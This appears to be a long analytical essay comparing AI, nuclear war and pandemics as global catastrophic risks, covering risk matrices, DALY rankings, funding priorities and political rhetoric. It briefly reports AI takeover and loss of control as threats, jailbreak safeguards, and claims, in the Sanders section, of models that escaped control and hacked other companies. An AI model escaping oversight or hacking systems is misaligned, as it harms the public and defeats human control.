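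Global catastrophic risks tend to be less likely the more people they would kill. Outbreaks that kill thousands are common, pandemics that kill millions are rare, and a pandemic that killed everyone would be rarer still.

The scores in the UK matrix do stand for actual quantities. Each band for likelihood and deaths is about five times as high as the one before, so moving up one step on either axis multiplies the expected deaths by about five. Adding a risk's two scores therefore roughly indicates its expected deaths. The box for likelihood 3 and impact 4, for example, covers about 2 expected deaths (1% of 201) to 50 (5% of 1,000), a 25-fold range. The scale is coarse but usable for sorting train crashes from heatwaves. It fails for pandemics and nuclear war because any realistic version of either belongs in the top row, where the boxes have no upper limit.

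### The RAND assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They turned to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a research centre that RAND runs for the government. The centre's 2024 study, by Willis and colleagues, covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe changes to the climate, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

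The study has a chapter on each threat, and every chapter covers the same points: how likely the threat is, what it could do, what drives it, how uncertain the evidence is, and whether the risk will change over the next decade. RAND says the study estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible".

Estimating a probability is feasible for asteroids. If an asteroid three kilometres across hits Earth about every ten million years, the chance of an impact within the study's thirty years is about 3 in a million. Estimating the probability of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is much harder, and Willis and colleagues found too little evidence or modelling to support a figure for AI.

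A single number for AI would also have been hard to define. The chapter groups AI's possible consequences under five headings: nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, disruption of social, economic and governmental systems, and the disempowerment of humanity. The first three overlap with the chapters on nuclear war, pandemics and climate, so a total for AI would depend on whether an analyst counted the shared harm under AI or under those other threats.

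The study does compare how the risk from each of the six threats is changing. In an October 2024 newsletter, RAND reported that overall global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade, while the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay constant. Researchers can often tell that a risk is rising without knowing how large it is. If more laboratories learn to alter viruses and nothing else changes, the risk of an engineered pandemic goes up, whether it started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

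An official deciding whether to spend the next dollar on AI or on pandemics would not find the answer in this study. It reflects more accurately than a matrix how little anyone knows, and it preserves differences that a score would erase, such as the difference between killing people and taking away their control over their lives. But readers have to make the overall comparison themselves, and many will rely on a number from somewhere else.

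### The Lancet Commission's pyramid

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026, measures threats in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs, and living for 10 years with a condition that takes away a fifth of a person's health counts as 2. COVID-19 caused roughly 500 million DALYs.

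The Lancet Commission counts as a threat anything that causes a great deal of future ill health and that policy can change. According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, it compares threats by their "amenable" DALYs from 2025 to 2100, which are the difference in DALYs between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one. In an invented example, if smoking caused 20 billion DALYs in the worst future and 8 billion in the best, its amenable burden would be 12 billion.

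*Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the 17 threats that the report arranges in a pyramid. Two threats with "extinction potential" are at the top: malicious AI, which includes using AI to make biological weapons, and nuclear conflict followed by famine. The tier below holds 15 "major catastrophic" threats, among them natural pandemics, climate change, conventional war, air pollution, smoking and poor mental health. Obesity has the largest amenable burden of the 15, at 23.1 billion DALYs, or about 46 COVID-19 pandemics, followed by low educational attainment and income inequality.

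Published descriptions disagree about how a threat qualifies for the second tier. Dockrill writes that each of the fifteen has more than a billion *avoidable* DALYs. Natalia Kanem, who co-chaired the Commission and formerly led the UN Population Fund, instead referred to the total burden in the Commission's main forecast. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes her as saying at the launch that each is forecast to reach a billion DALYs "in the reference scenario". The World Health Summit's summary and an earlier one by CSIS, a Washington think tank, also refer to the total, so Kanem's version is probably right. The difference matters when policy can prevent only a small part of the harm. A threat expected to cause 3 billion DALYs, of which policy could prevent only half a billion, would qualify under Kanem's definition but not under Dockrill's.

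The pyramid ranks nuclear war above natural pandemics, the reverse of the UK matrix. The Commission and the British officials may still agree on the facts, because they asked different questions. The officials asked what a war between other countries would do to the UK within a few years, while the Commission asked whether a nuclear war anywhere could end humanity by 2100.

### What extinction would cost in DALYs

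Kanem said that every one of the 17 threats was "measured in billions of DALYs". That can hold for the top two even at low probabilities, as a rough calculation shows. The calculation is an illustration and not the Commission's own. If 8 billion people died and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the loss would be:

8 billion × 40 = 320 billion DALYs

For the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the Commission cites the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which superforecasters gave about 0.4% and AI experts gave 3%. The expected losses are:

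0.004 × 320 billion ≈ 1.3 billion DALYs

0.03 × 320 billion = 9.6 billion DALYs

Both are well below the 23.1 billion for obesity. Extinction would be about 14 times as bad as the avoidable burden of obesity, but these forecasters thought it very unlikely, while obesity is already making hundreds of millions of people ill. The chance of extinction would have to be about 7% for its expected burden to equal that of obesity.

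However, this comparison overstates obesity relative to AI, because the 23.1 billion is the full difference between a bad future and a good one, while the 1.3 and 9.6 billion are discounted for the chance that the bad future won't happen. If we treated AI the same way as obesity, and accepted extinction as a plausible worst future, its amenable burden would be the full 320 billion. Whether AI ranks far below or far above obesity then depends on whether a 3% chance makes a future "plausible".

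The sum also includes only extinction. Smaller disasters change the comparison between AI and nuclear war. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would cost 32 billion DALYs on the same assumptions. With the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe and extinction, and with every catastrophe short of extinction at that minimum size, the expected losses by 2100 are:

| Threat | From extinction | From smaller catastrophes | Total |
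|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% × 320 billion = 1.2 billion | 1.75% × 32 billion = 0.6 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% × 320 billion = 0.2 billion | 3.93% × 32 billion = 1.3 billion | 1.5 billion |

By this measure the two risks are about the same size. Most of the expected loss from AI comes from the small chance that everyone dies, while the loss from nuclear war comes mostly from wars that leave survivors. Allowing for catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity would raise the totals and could easily change which risk is larger.

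### What DALYs leave out

DALYs measure healthy life lost by people who exist. The 320 billion therefore leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity died out, though they account for nearly all of the loss in Parfit's argument. An AI takeover that left everyone healthy would count as zero DALYs.

The Commission's treatment of education shows that the measure is poorly suited to extinction. Dockrill reports that more schooling would reduce the burden of disease partly by improving people's health and partly by slowing population growth. Counting a smaller population as a reduction in burden may be harmless when assessing schooling, but extinction also lowers the number of people who can fall ill. The Commission's main forecast is 246 billion DALYs of illness, disability and early death between 2025 and 2100, or about 3.3 billion a year. If humanity died out in 2050, a strict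 tally would add 320 billion for the deaths and subtract about 164 billion for the disease burden avoided over the next half century. Almost no one would accept that avoiding this burden makes extinction about half as bad.

The separate tier avoids such results by not ranking AI and nuclear war by DALYs. At 1.3 billion DALYs, AI would be near the bottom of the list. In the separate tier, it ranks above obesity, however large the burden of obesity becomes. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a short version of the reasoning, which is that the likelihood of both dangers remains low, but they "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity".

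This amounts to ranking threats by their worst outcome, which is defensible for anyone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths alone. But such a ranking needs a minimum probability, or the top tier would include every imaginable way for humanity to end. The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely before 2100. In the RAND study, the chance of a three-kilometre asteroid strike by then is less than 1 in 100,000, about a hundredth of the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from nuclear war. The cutoff must lie somewhere between those two probabilities, and close to it, a small difference in probability determines whether a threat is put in the top tier or left out entirely.

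Dockrill also mentions that the Commission left out mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, because nobody has made any yet and it is too early to quantify the danger. This omission is harder to justify, because no AI system able to kill everyone exists yet either. The Commission could reply that people can already misuse AI in dangerous ways, though the misuse seen so far has come nowhere near causing extinction.

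### Criticism of the Commission

Anderson points out that the estimates for AI date from a tournament held in 2022, and that some people in the industry now give much higher ones. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is over three times what the Commission's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. In the DALY calculation, a 10% chance gives 32 billion DALYs, more than obesity, and Elon Musk's 20% chance of "annihilation" gives 64 billion. Anderson also mentions the 25% chance that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave of things going "really, really badly", but that covers more than extinction, so it shouldn't be used in the same calculation.

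The expected loss from AI depends heavily on the probability assigned to it. Across the estimates that Anderson reports, which are personal judgements, the loss ranges from 1.3 billion to 64 billion DALYs. AI's tier doesn't reflect this difference, because AI is at the top of the pyramid at every probability between the lowest and highest estimates.

The Commission's category for AI is also narrower than the forecasts behind it. The pyramid lists *malicious* AI, while forecasters in the tournament estimated the chance of extinction from AI in general, including systems that nobody meant to be harmful but that people can no longer control. If the category covers only deliberate misuse, the forecasts of 0.4% and 3% are too high for it, and the pyramid omits loss of control. The second tier is limited to natural pandemics, so a laboratory-made virus seems to count only if someone used AI to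 design it. Ord, by contrast, rated the risk from engineered pandemics far above that from nuclear war.

The pyramid includes obesity and schooling as well as nuclear war, which many readers will find odd. Kanem called the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive", and it is broad because the Commission wanted to find the largest health losses that policy could prevent. A health ministry may well save more healthy years by acting on diet than by acting on nuclear weapons, which it does not control.

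The ranking within the second tier is less solid than a figure such as 23.1 billion makes it look. The Commission calculated each burden separately, so the burdens overlap and can't be added up. For example, obesity raises blood pressure, which is listed as a separate threat. The obesity entry also includes poor diet and low physical activity, and each of the three would have had a smaller burden if listed separately.

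## Do risks of similar size deserve similar priority?

The best use of a government's next million dollars depends on how much expected loss the money would remove. Even an accurate ranking of risks by size is not enough to work that out. Risks A and B have the same expected loss, but one of the two invented programmes against them would prevent 25 times as many deaths as the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the international standard ISO 31000 for the advice that managers should rank risks by expected harm and divide their effort in proportion. That rule is exactly right under some assumptions, but it goes wrong when one risk is much easier to reduce than another.

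### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created a framework for estimating this. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by a non-profit that gives careers advice, turns it into a formula with three factors:

- **Importance** is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
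- **Tractability** is the share of the problem that people would solve by doubling the effort they now put into it.
- **Neglectedness** is how little effort the problem already receives. An extra dollar is a larger percentage increase for a small field than for a big one.

Multiplied together, they give the good that an extra dollar would do:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

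The middle terms cancel, as they do when multiplying fractions.

In an invented example, risk E is ten times as large as risk F over the same ten years, but people already plan to spend a hundred times as much on E as on F.

| | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 20 million | 2 million |
| Lives saved by solving 1% of the problem | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 2% | 2% |
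| Planned spending | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.02% | 2% |
| Lives saved by the extra $1 million | 80 | 800 |

The next million dollars should go to F, the smaller risk, because it would save ten times as many lives there as it would if spent on E. If doubling the effort would solve 20% of E rather than 2%, the money would save the same number of lives on either risk.

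### Equal priority for unequal risks

F would not keep its advantage forever. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so each extra dollar usually achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of the budget achieves about as much as the last. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to

importance × tractability / spending

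As donors give more to F, its lead over E shrinks. When F's budget reaches $500 million, a tenth of E's, the next dollar would do equal good in either place, so the two risks would deserve equal priority for new money even though E is ten times as large.

At that point E has ten times the budget of F, as it should under the ISO rule. The rule is therefore right if returns diminish in this way and the risks are equally tractable. If F were ten times as tractable as E, the two should have equal budgets despite the tenfold difference in size.

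Two risks can therefore deserve equal priority even if they differ in size, so showing that AI is the smaller risk is not enough to show that it should get less of any additional funding. Someone could sign the 2023 statement, believe that AI is a tenth as large a risk as nuclear war, and still want governments to give both the same priority, because AI has received less attention or because early action on it would achieve more.

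The formula's results are rough. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference. It treats a total difference of three points or less, about thirtyfold, as a close call, and is reasonably confident only when the difference reaches four points, or a hundredfold. By that standard, the fivefold gap between the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk from AI and from nuclear war is far too small to settle which deserves more money.

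*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons. A field may be small because nobody has found anything useful to do in it. If researchers already know how many lives a vaccine programme saves per dollar, they can compare it with the alternatives without asking how neglected the disease is.

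### What people spend on the three threats

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown very fast. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The figures for the main funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grant-making platform Manifund, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is too high for AI alone because more than half of it is the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to each other. Neither total includes what AI companies spend on making their own systems safe.

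The amount of funding for pandemics depends on what is counted. Fletcher (2026) reports in *The Crisis That Didn't Happen* that the World Bank-hosted Pandemic Fund awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects in February 2026. 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic funding for biosecurity at around $1 billion a year, but says only a small fraction of it goes towards preventing pathogens that could threaten humanity as a whole. Pandemics in general are therefore much less neglected than the worst pandemics. Combining the importance of pandemics in general with the neglectedness of the worst ones would overstate the priority of both.

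Nuclear risk reduction receives the least philanthropic money of the three. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that quotes the Peace and Security Funding Map, puts this funding at $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest funders, announced in 2021 that it was leaving the field. Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest philanthropic funder of this work, has given just over $160 million in four decades. It also leads a group of funders that began with $10.2 million for two years, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*.

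With the 2025 total for AI and the 2021 total for nuclear war, donors spend about 21 times as much on AI. We can compare that ratio with the estimates of size from the 2022 forecasting tournament and from Ord:

| Estimate of size | AI's size relative to nuclear war | More risk per philanthropic dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 | About half | Nuclear war, about 40 times |
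| Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | 5 times | Nuclear war, about 4 times |
| Ord, existential catastrophe in 100 years | 100 times | AI, about 5 times |

If both risks were equally tractable, a donor who accepted the superforecasters' figures would give the next dollar to nuclear work, and one who accepted Ord's would give it to AI work. This is weak evidence for either choice, because none of the gaps reaches a hundredfold and the nuclear total is four years older than the AI total.

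It also leaves out government spending. Nine countries spent $119 billion on their nuclear arsenals in 2025, according to a figure from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons reported in Sharing4Good's *2025 Nuclear Weapons Spending Reaches $119 billion*. Supporters of deterrence would say that this money helps to prevent nuclear war, while the campaign calls it spending on "a false promise of security". If even 1% of it reduced the risk, that $1.19 billion would be more than twice what donors gave to AI safety in 2025. 80,000 Hours would normally count only direct effort as spending and account for the rest by lowering the tractability score, on the grounds that governments have probably already tried many of the promising approaches.

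Evidence about what limits each field may be more useful than the totals. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety funders often have too few staff to assess grants for all the money they have. A Coefficient manager says that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient and was encouraging people to apply for such jobs, but it says other major funders told it the same thing. The nuclear field, by contrast, seems to be short of money. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says that the Carnegie-led group awarded $5.4 million in its first round, out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Longview is raising money for this work, so it has an interest in describing the proposals as promising. Still, a donor with a million dollars to give this year might well achieve more in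 the nuclear field, while a skilled grantmaker might achieve more in AI.

### Counting one catastrophe twice

These comparisons treat the threats as separate, although AI could make both pandemics and nuclear war more likely.

An analyst can sort a disaster by its cause or by its means of harm. If someone uses AI to design a virus, AI is one of the causes and the virus is the means. The Lancet Commission includes AI-made biological weapons in its category of malicious AI. The better choice depends on the purpose. An agency that regulates AI companies needs to know how much harm their products might contribute to, whatever form it takes. A health ministry that stockpiles vaccines needs to know the total risk from viruses, because a vaccine works the same way whoever made the virus.

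Categories of AI risk also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has one category for people using AI as a weapon and another for dangerous abilities in the AI itself, and acknowledges that an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could belong in both.

Sorting risks by cause is also difficult because most disasters have several causes. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening and needs both help from an AI system and material from a careless supplier. Removing either would remove the whole risk, so in that sense each is responsible for the full 1%. Their shares add up to 2%, twice the actual risk.

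For the same reason, we can't simply add the probabilities of different threats. The chance that at least one of two events happens is

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% and the chance of a catastrophic pandemic is 6%, and that AI-assisted pandemics make up 4 percentage points of each figure. If the two kinds of catastrophe never otherwise happen together, the chance of at least one is 12%. Adding the two figures gives 16% because it counts AI-assisted pandemics twice. Adding the expected losses from the two risks also counts them twice.

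The choice of heading can change which threat ranks highest. The first row below uses the superforecasters' medians for a catastrophe by 2100. It adds the medians for natural and engineered pathogens, which gives only an approximate combined median. The amounts moved in the other two rows are invented.

| Sorting | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2.13% | 1.8% | 4% |
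| Move 0.5 points of AI-assisted pandemics from AI to pandemics | 1.63% | 2.3% | 4% |
| Move 1 point of AI-triggered wars from nuclear war to AI | 3.13% | 1.8% | 3% |

AI ranks above pandemics in the first row, below them in the second, and above every other risk in the third. The overall danger is the same in every row. Moving as little as 0.17 points would reverse the order of AI and pandemics.

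### How much could AI add to the risk of an epidemic?

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, tried to measure one of these overlaps by studying how large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, would affect the chance that people cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming that AI had reached one of thirteen levels of ability.

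The median expert gave these yearly chances:

| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to produce an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models closed and protect them against users who try to trick them into ignoring safety rules, and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts'.

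Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means the experts' estimate should have been 1.5% rather than 0.3%.

A later experiment suggests this would be too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial by the non-profit Active Site in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks. All had internet access, and half also had AI models from mid-2025, some with biological safeguards removed. The success rate on the main tasks was 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median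 forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

A test of practical work is better evidence of practical help than a score on written questions. But the trial was small, with about five people succeeding in one group and four in the other, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Newer models are also more capable. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without.

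Figures from the 2025 study illustrate how much the method of classifying risks matters. If AI raises the yearly chance of a pandemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, an analyst who classifies risks by the means of harm counts the whole 1.5% as pandemic risk. An analyst who attributes to AI whatever risk it adds counts 1.2 percentage points, or 80% of the total, as AI risk. With safeguards, AI's addition in the influenza scenario falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1.

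*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers much smaller disasters than people usually have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear war. A global catastrophe would kill at least 8,000 times as many people as an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Using a simple model, the paper estimates that much more capable AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. By comparison, the superforecasters' 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe implies at least 32 million expected deaths by 2100, or about 400,000 a year. AI-assisted epidemics would make a large difference to this comparison only if some of them could kill hundreds of millions of people, and these forecasts do not cover that possibility separately.

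### The objection to ranking threats

In the influenza scenario, the two safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. One is AI policy and the other is biosecurity policy, so an agency responsible for either threat could claim credit for the reduction or leave the work to the other agency.

Some organisations conclude that ranking threats is a mistake because it hides their shared causes and remedies. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* calls the risks it covers "deeply interconnected" and argues that governments cannot deal with them separately. One shared cause is hostility between great powers, which makes nuclear war more likely and makes it harder for countries to agree on limits for AI or share information about an outbreak.

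Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* describes a fund that works on this basis. The fund gave $1.67 million to ten projects in 2025, including talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts on nuclear weapons and talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and biosecurity. Founders Pledge says this approach finds opportunities that funds devoted to a single threat miss.

An invented example shows how such opportunities get lost. Three agencies are responsible for AI, pandemics and nuclear war respectively. Each can spend $10 million either on a programme that prevents 5,000 expected deaths from its own threat or on a diplomatic channel that prevents 3,000 expected deaths from each of the three threats. Each agency counts only the deaths from its own threat and so chooses its own programme. Nobody funds the channel, although it would prevent 9,000 expected deaths in total.

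The usual reply is that budgets are limited, so someone has to rank the risks. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) reports that its group of nuclear funders received nearly 500 applications and chose 12. Funders who refuse to compare threats still have to turn down proposals, and those decisions amount to an implicit ranking. Even the Global Challenges Foundation had to choose five risks for its report.

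Funders must choose, but they can rank programmes instead of threats. The diplomatic channel then comes first because its effects on all three threats count, and nobody has to decide whether to class an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI risk. A government also doesn't have to choose a single priority. 80,000 Hours points out that a large group should spread its effort over several problems and ask which of them should get more than they do now.

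Ranking programmes also has a weakness, because it requires estimating what each would achieve. Researchers can test a vaccine before a government buys it, but they can hardly measure how many wars a diplomatic channel has prevented. A funder who insists on good evidence may therefore still pass over the shared remedies.

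## How are these comparisons used in policy debate?

Politicians often argue for AI policies by likening AI to nuclear weapons or a pandemic, and rarely by estimating what each programme would achieve. Since 2023 they have used the comparison to get AI onto the agenda, to propose institutions like those for nuclear energy or public health, and to justify bans, pauses and treaties. A senator who wants to send people to prison for building an AI system needs a much more exact comparison than a leader who only wants other governments to discuss the subject.

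### Getting AI onto the agenda

In June 2023, two weeks after the 2023 statement appeared, UN Secretary-General Guterres opened a press briefing with it. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The statement contains no such claim about size. Guterres asked the world to take the warnings seriously, and a risk a tenth as large as nuclear war would have served that purpose equally well. He then turned to his main subject, hate and lies on digital platforms.

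In September 2023, European Commission President von der Leyen (2023) quoted the statement word for word to the European Parliament. She spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide the technology and urged members to adopt the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as soon as possible. Her argument, too, depended only on the claim that AI belonged among the world's priorities.

The British prime minister quoted the comparison the following month but immediately played it down. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told people not to lose sleep over extinction and noted that some experts think it will never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were worried. This argument rests on severity, so it works even if extinction from AI is much less likely than a nuclear war. It also led him to modest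 policies. He announced an institute to test AI models and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The headline of The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) nevertheless presented him as warning that the risks were the same size.

Von der Leyen and Sunak both went on to propose a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, rather than on a nuclear or health body. The panel assesses research for governments and can't inspect or forbid anything. That model makes sense for leaders who don't yet know the size of a risk, since they can set up such a panel without agreeing on how large the risk is.

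### Borrowing an institution

Guterres went further when a journalist asked what the UN could do. He said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. He admired the IAEA's technical knowledge and its regulatory powers, "even if limited", but added that only member states could create an AI equivalent. Three weeks earlier, the leaders of OpenAI had proposed a similar international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies released their systems.

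Anyone who proposes such an agency has to show that the danger is severe enough to justify intrusive inspections, and that inspectors could detect violations in a data centre as they can in a uranium plant. None of the six meanings of "comparable" covers the second point, because it concerns what kind of technology AI is, not the size of the risk.

The atomic comparison was made again on 23 September 2026, when France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that countries must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then", to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. He was comparing two technologies that can do both great good and great harm. His argument would hold even if AI were a much smaller danger than nuclear war, as long as it was still large enough to need international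 rules.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, spoke at the same meeting. Both had signed the 2023 statement, but in the remarks the press reported, they described the danger without comparing it to anything. Amodei said that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do, which resembles arms control. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that Altman asked for "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. This is closer to public health, where the International Health Regulations give a country 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it judges that an outbreak may be an international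 emergency.

So the two companies requested parts of both models without having to say which threat AI resembles in size. Their appeal was weakened somewhat because, as ABC News noted, both had released new AI models in the week since they called on the industry to "pace the frontier".

The United States rejected the proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create "new global governance", though he did not deny the danger in his reported remarks. President Donald Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques and recommended open-source models, which anyone can download. Nobody would propose that policy for nuclear weapons, which shows how little agreement there is that AI belongs in the same category.

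### Justifying bans, pauses and treaties

In a speech to technology companies on 30 June 2026, CIA director Ratcliffe said it "would not be misplaced" to call the capabilities of the leading AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He used the comparison to argue for speed, saying the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to be "aggressive" in adopting AI because rivals were doing the same (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*).

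Six weeks later, US Senator Sanders used the CIA director's phrase to demand the opposite, a pause in AI development. His open letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Sanders 2026) also attributes to the director the phrase "almost like a doomsday device", which does not appear in the prepared text of the June speech.

Ratcliffe was talking about what AI can do for the country that has it, while Sanders was talking about what happens when nobody controls it. The comparison with nuclear weapons can support both arguments, because nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage and endanger everyone. A government can't decide from the analogy alone whether to build AI faster or to stop.

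Bernie Sanders has used the comparison more than any other American politician. In May, before talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* noted that Reagan and Gorbachev had negotiated nuclear arms control at the height of the Cold War. It said the existential risk from AI "demands nothing less" and called for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban it under American law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

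The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the penalty by pointing to similar existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Later that month, Sanders also compared the size of the two dangers, which CBS News reported under the headline *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons* (2026).

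| Speaker | Request | What the comparison has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Guterres, June 2023 | Take the warnings seriously | A place among matters for action |
| Von der Leyen, September 2023 | Adopt the AI Act, create a scientific panel | A place among matters for action |
| Sunak, October 2023 | Test models, but don't rush to regulate | Similar severity in the worst case |
| Sanders, May 2026 | A treaty between the US and China | Similar rank as a matter for action |
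| Ratcliffe, June 2026 | Faster adoption of AI by the CIA | None of the six meanings, only similar strategic power |
| Sanders, September 2026 | A permanent ban with prison terms | Similar severity, and a probability high enough to justify the cost |
| Barrot, September 2026 | International regulation | None of the six meanings, only a similar mix of benefit and danger |

None of these speakers' arguments depends on the probabilities being similar. Even Sanders's case for a ban doesn't require AI to be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, as long as the harm the ban prevented would outweigh its drawbacks.

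His evidence also concerns several different events. The letter mentions AI-designed viruses that could lead to weapons killing tens of millions of people, and models that escaped control and hacked into other companies. Existing models designed the viruses and did the hacking, so a ban on superintelligence would not directly address either danger. The relevant part of his bill is the new regulator, which would monitor models for dangerous abilities and supervise their removal.

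### Does similar size call for similar governance?

The severity of a threat affects how much expense and inconvenience people should accept to reduce it, but which measures will work depends on how the threat operates. An asteroid several kilometres across might kill as many people as a nuclear war, but governments would need telescopes and a way to deflect it, not inspectors. People who argue that we should govern AI like nuclear weapons because it is as dangerous therefore also need to show that similar measures would work for AI.

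| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology | Nine governments | Nobody, for natural pathogens; many laboratories, for engineered ones | A few companies for the best models, anyone for models they can download |
| Detecting and counting | Good for missiles and nuclear material | Good for outbreaks, poor for secret laboratory work | Good for large data centres, poor for what the models can do |
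| Deterrence | Has held between states so far | Useless against nature, weak against terrorists | Possible between states, doubtful against a system beyond control |
| Peaceful benefits | Electricity and medicine, from related technology | Vaccines and medical research | Very large, and often from the same system |
| How harm spreads | Blast, fallout, then smoke and famine | From person to person | By copying across networks, or through other threats |

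The largest obstacle to copying nuclear arms control for AI is measuring what each country has. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country needs for one bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it was ahead.

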